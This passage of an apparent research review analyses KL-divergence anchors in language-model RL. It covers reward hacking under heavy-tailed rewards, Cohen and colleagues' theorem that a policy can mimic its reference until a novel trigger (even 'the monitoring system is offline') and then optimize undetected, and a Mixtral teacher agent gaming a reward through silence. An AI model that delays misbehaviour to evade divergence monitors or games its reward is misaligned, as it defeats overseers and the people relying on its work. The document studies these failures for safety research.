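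They applied no KL penalty, so the result does not show whether one would have stopped the attack. If the 43.78-point gibberish were as improbable as the Starling string, always writing it would raise the reward by more than the penalty only at a β below about 0.02. However, the gibberish was repetitive, so most of its KL divergence might come from the opening tokens, and the total could be much lower.

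*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack with a KL penalty at β = 1. The attacked score kept rising with divergence, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. But the researchers computed the KL on the tokens the policy wrote, and the reward model processed those tokens using a different vocabulary. Text that was likely under the reference policy could therefore reach the reward model as gibberish, which would not happen in normal training. They agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

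Heavy tails are more plausible in other kinds of reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulation to reach values thousands of times higher than normal, and graders whom a model can manipulate into writing an extremely high number. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 cannot produce a heavy tail.

### What training does with a heavy-tailed reward

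The theorems prove that bad policies with a tiny KL exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL would more likely both grow without limit, and utility might rise too. They think the bad outcome is more likely under a KL budget. They argue informally that a policy can use its budget to improve its answers, exploit the reward error more often, or exploit it more severely. Once the average reward is large, exploiting the error more severely raises reward the most for the same KL, and giving up some answer quality frees KL for this.

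They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a deliberately bad proxy, made by taking a reward model as the true utility and adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The theorem's policies, by contrast, look normal almost all the time, so this run is better evidence that a huge reward can overwhelm an adjustable penalty than that training finds the low-KL solution.

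In a simulation of picking the best of N samples, utility kept rising up to N = 65,536 when the error was normally distributed. When the error was moderately heavy-tailed, utility in most cases peaked around N = 100 to 1,000, a KL of roughly 4 to 6 nats, and then declined.

Zhang, Li and colleagues saw a similar rise and collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty at β = 1. They made its proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. The heavy tail is not the only cause of the collapse, because raising scores to a power also makes large scores larger. The 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256, which acts like dividing β by 128 for that response, and the earlier odds formula predicts trouble from that alone.

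A commenter on the 2024 post objected that developers could easily catch the rare high-reward outputs, because any output rewarding enough to change the policy would stand out in the training logs. The researchers accepted this and changed their description of detection from "impossible" to "difficult". They still worried about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

### Bounded rewards

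Kwa and colleagues propose using a light-tailed or bounded reward. If every response scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2). At 0.002 nats the limit is about 0.03 points, compared with a gain of 200 in the worked example. The bound has to apply to each response. Squashing the average reward into a fixed range makes the problem worse, because the policy then gains almost nothing from further reward and does best by reducing its KL, which returns utility to the reference's level.

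Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards on Gemma2-2B in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Capping the reward reduced hacking, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through a sigmoid, a curve that levels off at 0 and 1. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% against its starting point, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the raw reward. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average failed completely, presumably because the average rose along with the hacked scores.

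Bounding the reward discards useful information when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Even when the reward has a ceiling, a small β can still make a rare behavior routine, as in the previous section. The result then depends on how much probability the reference gives to responses near the ceiling. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyzes this case for methods that steer a model's outputs without retraining it. It uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum reward.

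## Why a learned reference cannot rule out unusual actions in new situations

The calculations so far took the reference's probability for a rare behavior as given. Cohen and colleagues work out how much probability an imitator must assign to such behavior in a new situation, and argue that a more careful imitator would do the same. Their proof gives exact bounds for an idealized imitator, under assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

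### Near the reference and infinitely far from the people

The earlier example, in which the reference takes an action 1% of the time, is an instance of the paper's Proposition 1. For every ε > 0, KL(τ ‖ ρ) and KL(π ‖ ρ) can both be at most ε while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. The proof uses a trusted coin that never lands heads and a reference coin that lands heads with probability ε/2 (taking ε to be 1 or less), which replaces the 1% in the example.

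The trained policy is a copy of the reference in both the proof and the example, but a policy that differs from the reference can also have a small KL divergence from it. With ε = 0.01, the reference coin lands heads once in 200 flips on average. A trained coin that lands heads three times in 200 has a KL divergence of only 0.0065 nats from the reference.

The probability of heads in this proof is arbitrary. The rest of the theory is about where such probabilities come from in a learned reference and how large they must be.

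### A Bayesian imitator and an alarm nobody has heard

A Bayesian imitator keeps many hypotheses about how the trusted people behave, weights each one by its probability given the record so far, and predicts the weighted average:

ρ(action | history) = sum over hypotheses h of w(h | history) · h(action | history)

After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

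Suppose an imitator learns from a clerk's records how to pay a company's invoices, and it has two hypotheses. Under the first, the clerk always pays the supplier. Under the second, the clerk pays the supplier until a fire alarm sounds, then sends every later payment to one particular outside account. The second hypothesis starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and no alarm has ever sounded.

The imitator now sees a million ordinary payments. Both hypotheses gave each of them the same probability, so both gave the whole record the same probability L. The new weight of the second hypothesis is

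0.001 · L / (0.001 · L + 0.999 · L) = 0.001

The million observations have changed nothing, because the two hypotheses disagree only about what happens after an alarm.

When an alarm then sounds, the imitator gives a misdirected payment a probability of 1 in 1,000. A trained policy that always misdirects the first payment therefore adds ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. After that payment, only the second hypothesis fits the history, so the imitator predicts misdirection with certainty and later misdirected payments add nothing. The total is 6.9 nats whether the policy diverts ten payments or ten million, although its divergence from the real clerk is infinite.

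The total is the same if the first hypothesis allows for mistakes by giving the outside account a probability of 1 in 10,000 on any payment. The first misdirected payment then adds 6.81 nats, the second adds 0.095, and the rest add almost nothing, for a total of 6.91. If the hypothesis that predicts these payments has weight w when the alarm sounds, the total can never exceed ln(1/w), because the weighted average gives any sequence of payments at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. This explains the switching cost described earlier. A Bayesian reference continues an unusual pattern because the first few steps shift its weight onto a hypothesis that predicts the rest.

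The record is much better at excluding misbehavior in familiar situations. A third hypothesis is that the clerk misdirects one payment in a thousand whether or not an alarm has sounded. A million correct payments multiply its weight by 0.999^1,000,000, or about e^(−1,000). *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) makes the general point that when observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory comes to dominate the others. If alarms occurred in that distribution, a long enough record would include some and show how the clerk responds. If no alarm has ever sounded, the record doesn't show this, however many payments it contains.

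The strange hypothesis may deserve far less weight than 1 in 1,000, but the KL grows slowly as the weight shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of the weight. The total is 20.7 nats at a weight of one in a billion and 69 nats at one in 10^30. Once an alarm has sounded and the clerk has paid the supplier as usual, the second hypothesis is ruled out, but hypotheses about floods or a second alarm remain. Working out how much weight these must have requires a full list of hypotheses and a rule for weighting them.

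### Solomonoff induction and the length of a program

Cohen and colleagues' list contains every possible computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the string outputs it. K depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every object.

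Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is Bayesian prediction with programs as the hypotheses. Each program reads the history and a supply of random bits, then outputs the next symbol. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves the weight. If a language had only four programs, of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to one, as do the weights of the infinitely many programs in the real construction. Some programs never finish on some inputs, so the probabilities a program assigns to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one.

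This makes the imitator extremely open-minded. It gives some weight from the start to every pattern of behavior that a program can produce, and lowers that weight only when the record contradicts the pattern. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, notes that researchers often regard Solomonoff's theory as a gold standard for formal theories of learning, although several results show failures of its predictor. The failure of KL anchors comes directly from the imitator's open-mindedness.

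### Theorem 1

The theorem uses an idea from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which studies how an agent might avoid "unprecedented events". An event E is a set of histories, such as all those in which a fire alarm has just sounded. It is unprecedented at time t if the history at time t is in E and no earlier history was.

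Let U be a computable function that scores the agent's whole history up to some final step, and let the reference ρ be a Solomonoff imitator of the trusted people. Suppose that E happens for the first time at time t. Let v be any value below the best expected score that any policy could get from there on, as judged by the agent's own model of its environment. Theorem 1 says that some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

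KL(π ‖ ρ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(u)] · ln 2

Here d is a constant that depends only on the programming language, and u is a version of the target v that the proof requires. The KL covers all the agent's remaining actions and is the maximum over every sequence of observations the environment could produce.

The proof follows the fire-alarm case, with programs in place of the clerk hypotheses. For any program s on the imitator's list, we can write a program s′ that runs s until E happens, then searches for a policy with an expected score above the target and acts on it. Writing s′ takes the text of s, a test for E, a definition of U, the target, and some fixed connecting code, so s′ is at most B = d + K(E) + K(U) + K(u) bits longer than s. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−B) times that of s.

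Until E happens, s and s′ give the same probabilities to everything. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factors, so the ratio between the weights stays at its initial value, however long the record is.

This construction works for every program on the list. The weights of the original programs add up to one, so the weights of their modified versions add up to at least 2^(−B). After E, all the modified versions follow the high-scoring policy π. The imitator's average therefore gives every sequence of future actions at least 2^(−B) times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the imitator's is then at most B · ln 2 for every sequence, and so is the KL divergence, which is an average of these logarithms.

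The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits to nats. The 2024 preprint of the paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, this makes the bound about twice as large, so it is still true but looser than the one the proof supports. If the extra code in s′ takes 30 bits, the proof gives 20.8 nats and the printed formula gives 43.3. A KL divergence of 20.8 nats is enough to make a behavior certain when the reference shows it about once in a billion tries.

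### How many bits the bound involves

The least intuitive term is K(u). The search inside s′ can only approach the best possible score from below and cannot detect when it has reached it, so it needs a target. For technical reasons, the target has to be multiplied by the probability that the agent's environment model gave to all the observations so far, and u is the result. Although u can be extremely small, a few leading digits and a scale are enough to describe it. Nine or ten binary digits get within 0.2% of the best score. If the observations so far had a total probability of 2^(−1,000,000), writing the scale takes about 29 more bits, for a total of roughly 40 bits, or 27 nats.

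The length of the record affects the bound only through this scale, and ten times as many observations add about 4 bits. More data from familiar situations therefore raises the KL divergence of the switch by a few nats at most, if at all.

K(U) depends on the length of the shortest description of the goal. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so an instruction to find the actions with the highest total reward is short even if carrying it out takes vast computation and produces plans no person would think of. If the reward arrives as a number among the agent's observations, U is just the sum of those numbers. The bound does not depend on how harmful the resulting behavior is or how little it resembles anything the trusted people have done. A function that captured everything the designers care about would presumably take many more bits to describe, so the theorem gives a tighter bound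 on the KL divergence for a crude proxy than for the true utility.

The theorem does not specify d, and a realistic total could easily be several hundred bits. At 300 bits the bound is 208 nats, so a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the agent's whole lifetime might well exclude the switch. But a per-token limit of 0.01 nats allows 10,000 nats over a million tokens, which is enough for about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, of extra program length.

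With a KL penalty instead of a budget, whether switching behaviors improves the objective depends on the reward. At β = 0.1, a switch of 20.8 nats lowers the objective once, by 2.08 points. If the new behavior earns 0.01 points more per step than the old one, the total gain exceeds the penalty after 208 steps. Any fixed β therefore matters less as the agent continues.

### Waiting for something new

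Cohen and colleagues point out that, unless the goal requires urgent action, a policy can copy the reference until an unprecedented event occurs and then start to optimize. By the chain rule, the copied steps add no KL, so the whole KL budget is still available when the policy starts to optimize, and anyone monitoring the divergence would see zero until the event.

They prove in Proposition 2 that such events never run out. As t grows, the lowest complexity among the unprecedented events after time t grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the history has reached length T", which happens only once and has complexity of about K(T). Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, and Zvonkin and Levin showed in 1970 that the lowest complexity among all numbers above t grows this slowly.

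Suppose an agent has taken a trillion steps. Writing down a typical number of that size takes about 40 bits, but describing the next power of two, 2^40, takes only about 10 bits, and that step is only about 10% further on. If the agent has taken a trillion times a trillion steps, describing the next power of two takes about 12 bits. Squaring the length of the history therefore adds only about two bits to the description of a trigger set to the next power of two.

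With powers of two, the agent never has to wait longer than it has already been running. Under Proposition 2, the wait can be much longer. The simplest event yet to come may not happen within the agent's lifetime, so the proposition is less alarming than it sounds for an agent with a fixed horizon. Real events, such as the first request in some language or the first day that the monitoring system is offline, can come sooner but usually take more bits to describe.

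Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make this idea of novelty more precise with stopping complexity, the length of the shortest computable rule that reads the history from the start and stops exactly at the present moment. A moment with a short rule is easy to distinguish from everything before it. They write that the future under a Solomonoff-type prior becomes ambiguous at such moments, and they use that ambiguity to make their agent cautious.

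Their paper also shows that the imitator's uncertainty varies over time. Confidence in a statement about the entire future, such as "all future rewards will be non-negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function, which is close to the result in Proposition 2 about unprecedented events. Confidence in a statement about the near future typically becomes high much earlier. So a Solomonoff-style reference could be an effective anchor at most moments and a very weak one at a few, and an average over many moments would mostly reflect the moments when it is effective.

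### What the theorem assumes

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues work with computable approximations that approach it as computing time grows. Their theorem therefore describes the limit and does not establish anything about any particular model, which they call the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there should worry people who are building increasingly careful predictors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that large neural networks are biased towards simple explanations, and they cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in support of treating the ideal agent as a model of advanced ones.

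This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't supply a number. The mechanism works for any reference whose learning leaves some weight on hypotheses that agree with the record and differ outside it, as the clerk example showed with only two hypotheses. That requires much less than Solomonoff induction, which also guarantees a minimum weight for every such hypothesis. A neural network doesn't store a list of weighted hypotheses, and nobody has derived a comparable minimum for one. It could leave much less probability on a particular bad action than 2^(−B), or much more. The paper's experiment with the language model Mixtral supports parts of the argument, but not the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple.

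The theorem also treats the agent's life as one long history. The reference is conditioned on everything the policy has already done, including the switch, so it gives the new pattern high probability afterwards. Language-model training usually works with separate responses or conversations, and the reference starts each one fresh. A policy that misbehaves in every conversation therefore incurs the KL penalty for switching each time. At β = 0.1 and 20.8 nats, the misbehavior has to gain more than 2.08 extra points per conversation, which a short conversation may not offer. In this respect, the theory applies best to long-running agents with continuous memory. However, a single limit for a whole lifetime is stricter than the usual practice, since it never resets.

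The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, so an optimizer that finds the best policy within the limit does at least as well. The optimizer in the paper's formal definitions finds it by running through all possible policies with unlimited time. A training run that learns by trial and error would rarely sample a one-in-a-billion behavior even once, as calculated earlier, and it can reinforce behavior only in situations that come up during training. The theorem is more relevant to a system that plans, which can work out the value of an action without having tried it.

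The agent's planning is also limited, because the theorem's expected score comes from its own model of the environment. That model is also a Solomonoff mixture and is uncertain about what happens after an unprecedented event. The agent may therefore switch to a plan that fails in the real world, and a failed plan could still do damage.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that maximizing the proxy reward would be harmful, which is the situation KL anchors are meant for. Their theorem shows that the anchor would then do little to prevent that harm. If the reward were accurate, an anchor this weak would be harmless or even useful.

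Readers in a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper disagreed about whether imitation is the weak point. One argued that if you can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, you can probably extrapolate normal behavior to it as well, so an anchor to past behavior isn't obviously more limited than the reward. Another replied that reward extends further than behavior, because a person might happily reward an agent for winning at chess or curing malaria even if that person would never have taken some of the steps involved.

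The reply seems right about goals with a recognizable end point, and its point is also why the theorem is uncomfortable. In the theorem, U assigns a score to every possible history, including those that follow an unprecedented event, but the record of the trusted people doesn't show what they would do after such an event. The reward therefore determines the agent's behavior there. As the first commenter points out, a reward model can be as unreliable as an imitator in a new situation, and the agent would then be confidently maximizing something meaningless. This doesn't help the anchor, because a faulty reward model still pushes the agent in some direction, and a faulty imitator fails to counteract that push.

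Another reader compared the result to adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker is limited to small changes in the pixels and the optimizer to a small KL divergence, but neither limit measures what people care about.

### References that are too confident

A reference can also fail in the opposite way, by being too certain in new situations. Researchers who used KL anchors for robot control found this problem before the recent work on language models. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied it in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their agents learn movements from a few expert demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning, while a KL penalty keeps them near a reference fitted to the demonstrations.

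The reference policies were neural networks that output a normal distribution over actions, with a mean and a standard deviation for each state of the robot. If the trained policy and the reference have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by a distance m, the KL divergence between them is m²/(2σ²) nats. For m = 0.5, that is 12.5 nats at σ = 0.1, 1,250 nats at σ = 0.01 and 125,000 nats at σ = 0.001.

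Rudner and colleagues found that the standard deviation σ shrank in states unlike the demonstrations. It should grow there, because the network has no information about what an expert would do. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, σ was small near the expert's movements and fell almost to zero elsewhere, and it kept falling there as the network trained. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrations, so the network uses its capacity on them and nothing keeps its predictions uncertain elsewhere.

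During reinforcement learning, the penalty pulled the policy very strongly towards whatever mean the network output in unfamiliar states, even when that action was poor. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each training update, grows without limit as the reference's variance goes to zero. Agents learned slowly and unstably, and ended up worse than they could have been. Setting a minimum variance would stop the gradient from exploding, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards bad actions. The Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

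They instead used a reference based on a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is small near the demonstrations and grows farther from them. This removed the instability, and the resulting agents did much better than earlier methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

A higher standard deviation in unfamiliar states speeds up learning, but it also loosens the constraint in the way that worries Cohen and colleagues. If the standard deviation in such a state rises to 1, moving the action by 0.5 adds only 0.125 nats to the KL penalty, and the policy can do more or less what the reward favors. Rudner and colleagues wanted the agent to have that freedom because they trusted the reward and used the reference as a source of useful hints. Someone who distrusts the reward wants the anchor to hold in those states.

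An overconfident reference would keep the robot hand close to one action in an unfamiliar state, but that action would be an extrapolation no expert had approved, and whether it was safe would be a matter of luck. A well-calibrated reference spreads its probability over many actions when the experts' choice is uncertain, so a KL anchor to it permits unusual actions. Neither kind of reference gives the anchor information that the demonstrations lacked.

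Language models don't output normal distributions, so they can't be overconfident to the same degree. A token that the reference gives a probability of one in a billion adds about 21 nats when a policy always chooses it, far less than 125,000. An overconfident language model could still strongly penalize a new behavior if it kept predicting its usual one, as in the earlier case of 1 nat per token. Measurements are needed to tell which of the two failures is more common in language models. The harmful answers that Angell and colleagues sampled from safety-trained models suggest that the constraint is more often too loose, at least for plainly worded requests, but those requests were not especially novel.

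To try to avoid both failures, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that declines to act and asks a person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

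## Experiments with KL limits on language models

No one can run the idealized imitator in Theorem 1, so Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent under a strict KL budget relative to a real language model, and it learned to say nothing. Other researchers have varied the weight of an ordinary KL penalty, which failed to stop reward hacking in some runs and limited useful learning in others.

### A teacher rewarded for cheerful students

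The reference policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a DistilBERT classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens, and the agent's objective was the total reward over the chat.

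Cheerful replies are a plausible sign of good teaching as long as the teacher talks roughly as Mixtral would, but nobody would want a teacher to maximize them above all else. Cohen and colleagues chose this reward because many real rewards have the same weakness.

The agent was a single layer of about 393 million weights that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and changed the next-token probabilities, while Mixtral's own weights stayed fixed. The layer also set the share of the remaining KL budget to use on each token, which was one sixteenth before training. The software then mixed the layer's distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that used that amount of KL. Over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps, the researchers gradually raised the budget for the whole chat from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats.

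They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the four earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimized. Discarding it is reasonable in a study of what a capable optimizer would do, but it leaves only three runs at each budget, all with the same reference model and task.

### How the agents used their budgets

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student's replies were then empty too, and DistilBERT scored them as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5.

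That is a mediocre score for a single reply, but the total depends on how many replies fit into 256 tokens. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 10. Six ordinary replies earn at most 6 points, even if the student is delighted every time, while 25 silent replies earn 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. It was mostly exploiting the summing of rewards across replies, since the total would have favored short exchanges even if the classifier had judged every reply correctly.

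Most of the KL came from the first few teacher turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so the agent could continue with little additional KL. As described earlier, switching to a new behavior adds more KL than continuing it.

A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to change the spacing or to make sure that every turn was empty. They still used almost all of it trying to switch to silence, with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues call the overall result bad but not catastrophic. They point out that a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you" would probably find the silence condescending.

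To compare the agents with the reference, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge pairs of transcripts on two questions.

| Pair | Judge called the first "better" | Judge called the first "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base Mixtral | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent against base Mixtral | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

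The widths of the 95% confidence intervals imply about 300 pairs per comparison. The intervals measure variation between transcripts and give little information about how much the results would change if the agents were retrained. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a weak judge by current standards, but the preferences are lopsided, and it doesn't take much skill to notice that a teacher has stopped talking.

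The two agents did about equally badly against base Mixtral on quality, but the judge clearly preferred the 10-nat agent when it compared them directly. The agents differed more on complexity, with the 10-nat agent seeming more complex than Mixtral in 29% of pairs and the 20-nat agent in only 4%. This fits the 10-nat agent being partly silent and the 20-nat agent almost completely silent.

### Longer chats with the same total budget

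Cohen and colleagues then doubled the chats to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budgets the same and trained the agents for another 3 million steps. This halved the per-token budget, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat agent. If behavior depended on the per-token budget, the longer chats should have looked more like Mixtral's.

Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a KL limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20. Most of the KL falls in the opening turns, which made up a smaller share of a longer chat, so a larger share of the chat came after the switch.

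A 10-nat budget over 256 tokens and a 20-nat budget over 512 tokens both allow 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with 10 nats only partly switched to silence, while the agent with 20 nats switched almost completely. A developer who monitored only KL per token could not have distinguished the two agents.

### The argument from e^10

The experiment measures the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral, but a safety argument depends on its divergence from people, which Cohen and colleagues estimate. A policy that always shows some behavior diverges by more than 10 nats from any source that shows it in fewer than one in 22,026 (about e^10) conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like the student's. So the agent's divergence from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data is probably above 10 nats, although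 its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10.

If this is right, silent teaching is more probable under Mixtral than among people, and the optimizer exploited the difference. Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that an imitator easily shows simple behavior that its demonstrators would not. Such behavior rarely appears in ordinary samples, but an optimizer increases reward by finding it.

The estimate is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that the policy is always silent, and the 10-nat agents were not. If a policy were silent in only half its chats, the partial-adoption formula would guarantee a divergence above 10 nats only if people were silent in fewer than about one in 1.9 billion conversations. For an always-silent agent with a 20-nat budget, the threshold is one in 485 million. It is hard to be confident about frequencies that low, because text on the web includes unfinished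 scripts and worksheets with blank lines after each speaker's name, and a model trained on it may have learned silent dialogue from them. Cohen and colleagues offer their conclusion as a guess, and nobody has counted such conversations in the training data.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The theory behind the experiment rests on four claims:

- An imitator must give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take.
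- An optimizer can amplify that probability.
- Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions.
- A careful imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, above all in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues say that they did not verify the claim about short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably the best strategy for this reward, but the best strategy for a different reward might have been an elaborate plan. This matters because the theorem's small KL bound applies to the highest-reward policies only if their descriptions are short. The experiment doesn't show that a complicated harmful plan would fit within 20 nats.

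They regard the other three claims as demonstrated. The evidence for amplification is direct, since the agents steered Mixtral into a pattern it would almost never have started by itself. The claim about simple behaviors has less support, because the experiment involved only one behavior. A stronger test would compare a simple behavior with a complicated one that people show equally rarely, and measure the KL needed to adopt each. The agent's design may also have favored simplicity, since a single layer on top of a frozen model can't learn very complicated strategies.

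The theorem concerns an agent that can wait for an unprecedented event and optimize after it, but in these chats the agent switched to silence in an ordinary conversation. The researchers also didn't vary how much data the reference had learned from, so they could not check the prediction that more data barely raises the KL of a switch. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would choose. The researchers conclude that both the reference and the training process were too weak to validate the theory directly.

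The experiment shows that a useless policy could score well even under an enforced limit of 20 nats on a whole conversation, which is stricter than usual practice.

### Varying the penalty against reward hacking

Most developers who use an anchor use a penalty with a fixed weight, so the obvious experiment is to vary the weight and see whether hacking stops. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a language model judge to assign rewards.

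The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge that stands in for true utility. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges were trained to imitate its scores. One of these was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba, which gave a score without writing out any reasoning. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, was then trained to get high scores from this smaller judge.

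The KL weights were 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy showed similar reward hacking at every weight when gpt-oss-120b evaluated it. In the runs without a penalty, the scores from the training judge rose toward the maximum of 9, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell.

According to the paper, the policies reached high scores from the training judge when the KL weight was larger than 0.01. "Smaller" would make more sense, because a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach. The finding about hacking covers all the weights in either case.

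The odds formula helps explain why none of these weights made much difference. Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, so a response one standard deviation above average has an advantage of 1 whatever the original scale. At a weight of 0.1, an advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a behavior by about 22,026, as in the earlier example, and lighter weights multiply them by far more. If the formula is roughly right for GRPO, even the heaviest penalty in the sweep was too weak to prevent behavior that the reference shows once in tens of thousands of responses.

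Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty during training. As the responses in a group become more alike, a difference of a tenth of a point in the judge's score can count as much as a difference of two points did at the start, but the KL term is not rescaled in this way.

Liu and colleagues note that their result agrees with 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve scores from the gold-standard judge. Fu and colleagues, however, did reduce hacking by raising the KL coefficient to 0.1. The two studies used different reward models and reward scaling, so the same coefficient can be a strong penalty in one training run and a negligible one in another. A coefficient much higher than 0.1 might have stopped the hacking in Liu and colleagues' runs, but it might also have stopped the policy from learning anything, as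 happened when Cohen and colleagues raised their fixed penalty.

The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, is a proxy. Liu and colleagues found that policies could learn to deceive it too, so "true utility" in this study means utility as judged by one language model.

### Penalties that hold back useful learning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, measured the effect of a KL penalty when the reward is reliable. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark, where a program can check the final answer. They used GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, with no penalty and with a KL weight of 0.04.

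They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and measured calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Training | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
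| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 66.0% | 31.2% | 0.240 |
| DAPO, KL penalty | 57.0% | 47.8% | 0.129 |
| GSPO, no penalty | 70.1% | 30.4% | 0.260 |
| GSPO, KL penalty | 59.0% | 46.9% | 0.131 |

The penalty halved the gain in mathematics under GRPO and cut it by more than a third under the other two algorithms. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH accuracy by about 12 points under all three. With the penalty, however, the models kept nearly all of their factual accuracy and most of their calibration.

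Li and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on tokens to which the reference gives almost no probability, where the penalty can grow without limit. They write that the penalty "forbids exploration" of such tokens, which might lead to new reasoning strategies.

This is compatible with the argument that rare behavior needs little KL, although the two seem to conflict. In the GRPO update for a token, the reward term is weighted by the response's advantage, and the KL penalty opposes it with a weight of 0.04 × (log ratio + 1). If half the responses in a group are correct, a correct one has an advantage of 1. The penalty then outweighs the reward only if the token is more than 26 billion times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so it doesn't rule out unlikely tokens.

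The advantage of a correct response shrinks as the model improves. If seven of eight responses are correct, it falls to 0.38, and the penalty outweighs it at a ratio of about 4,700. If all eight are correct, the advantage is zero and only the penalty acts, pulling the policy back toward the reference. So the penalty probably limits how firmly a model can adopt a new way of reasoning more than whether it can try one.

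Li and colleagues proposed a replacement for the KL penalty that caps the penalty for making a token more likely, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. This only partly supports their diagnosis, because the replacement also greatly weakens the penalty on moderate increases, which might explain the improvement.

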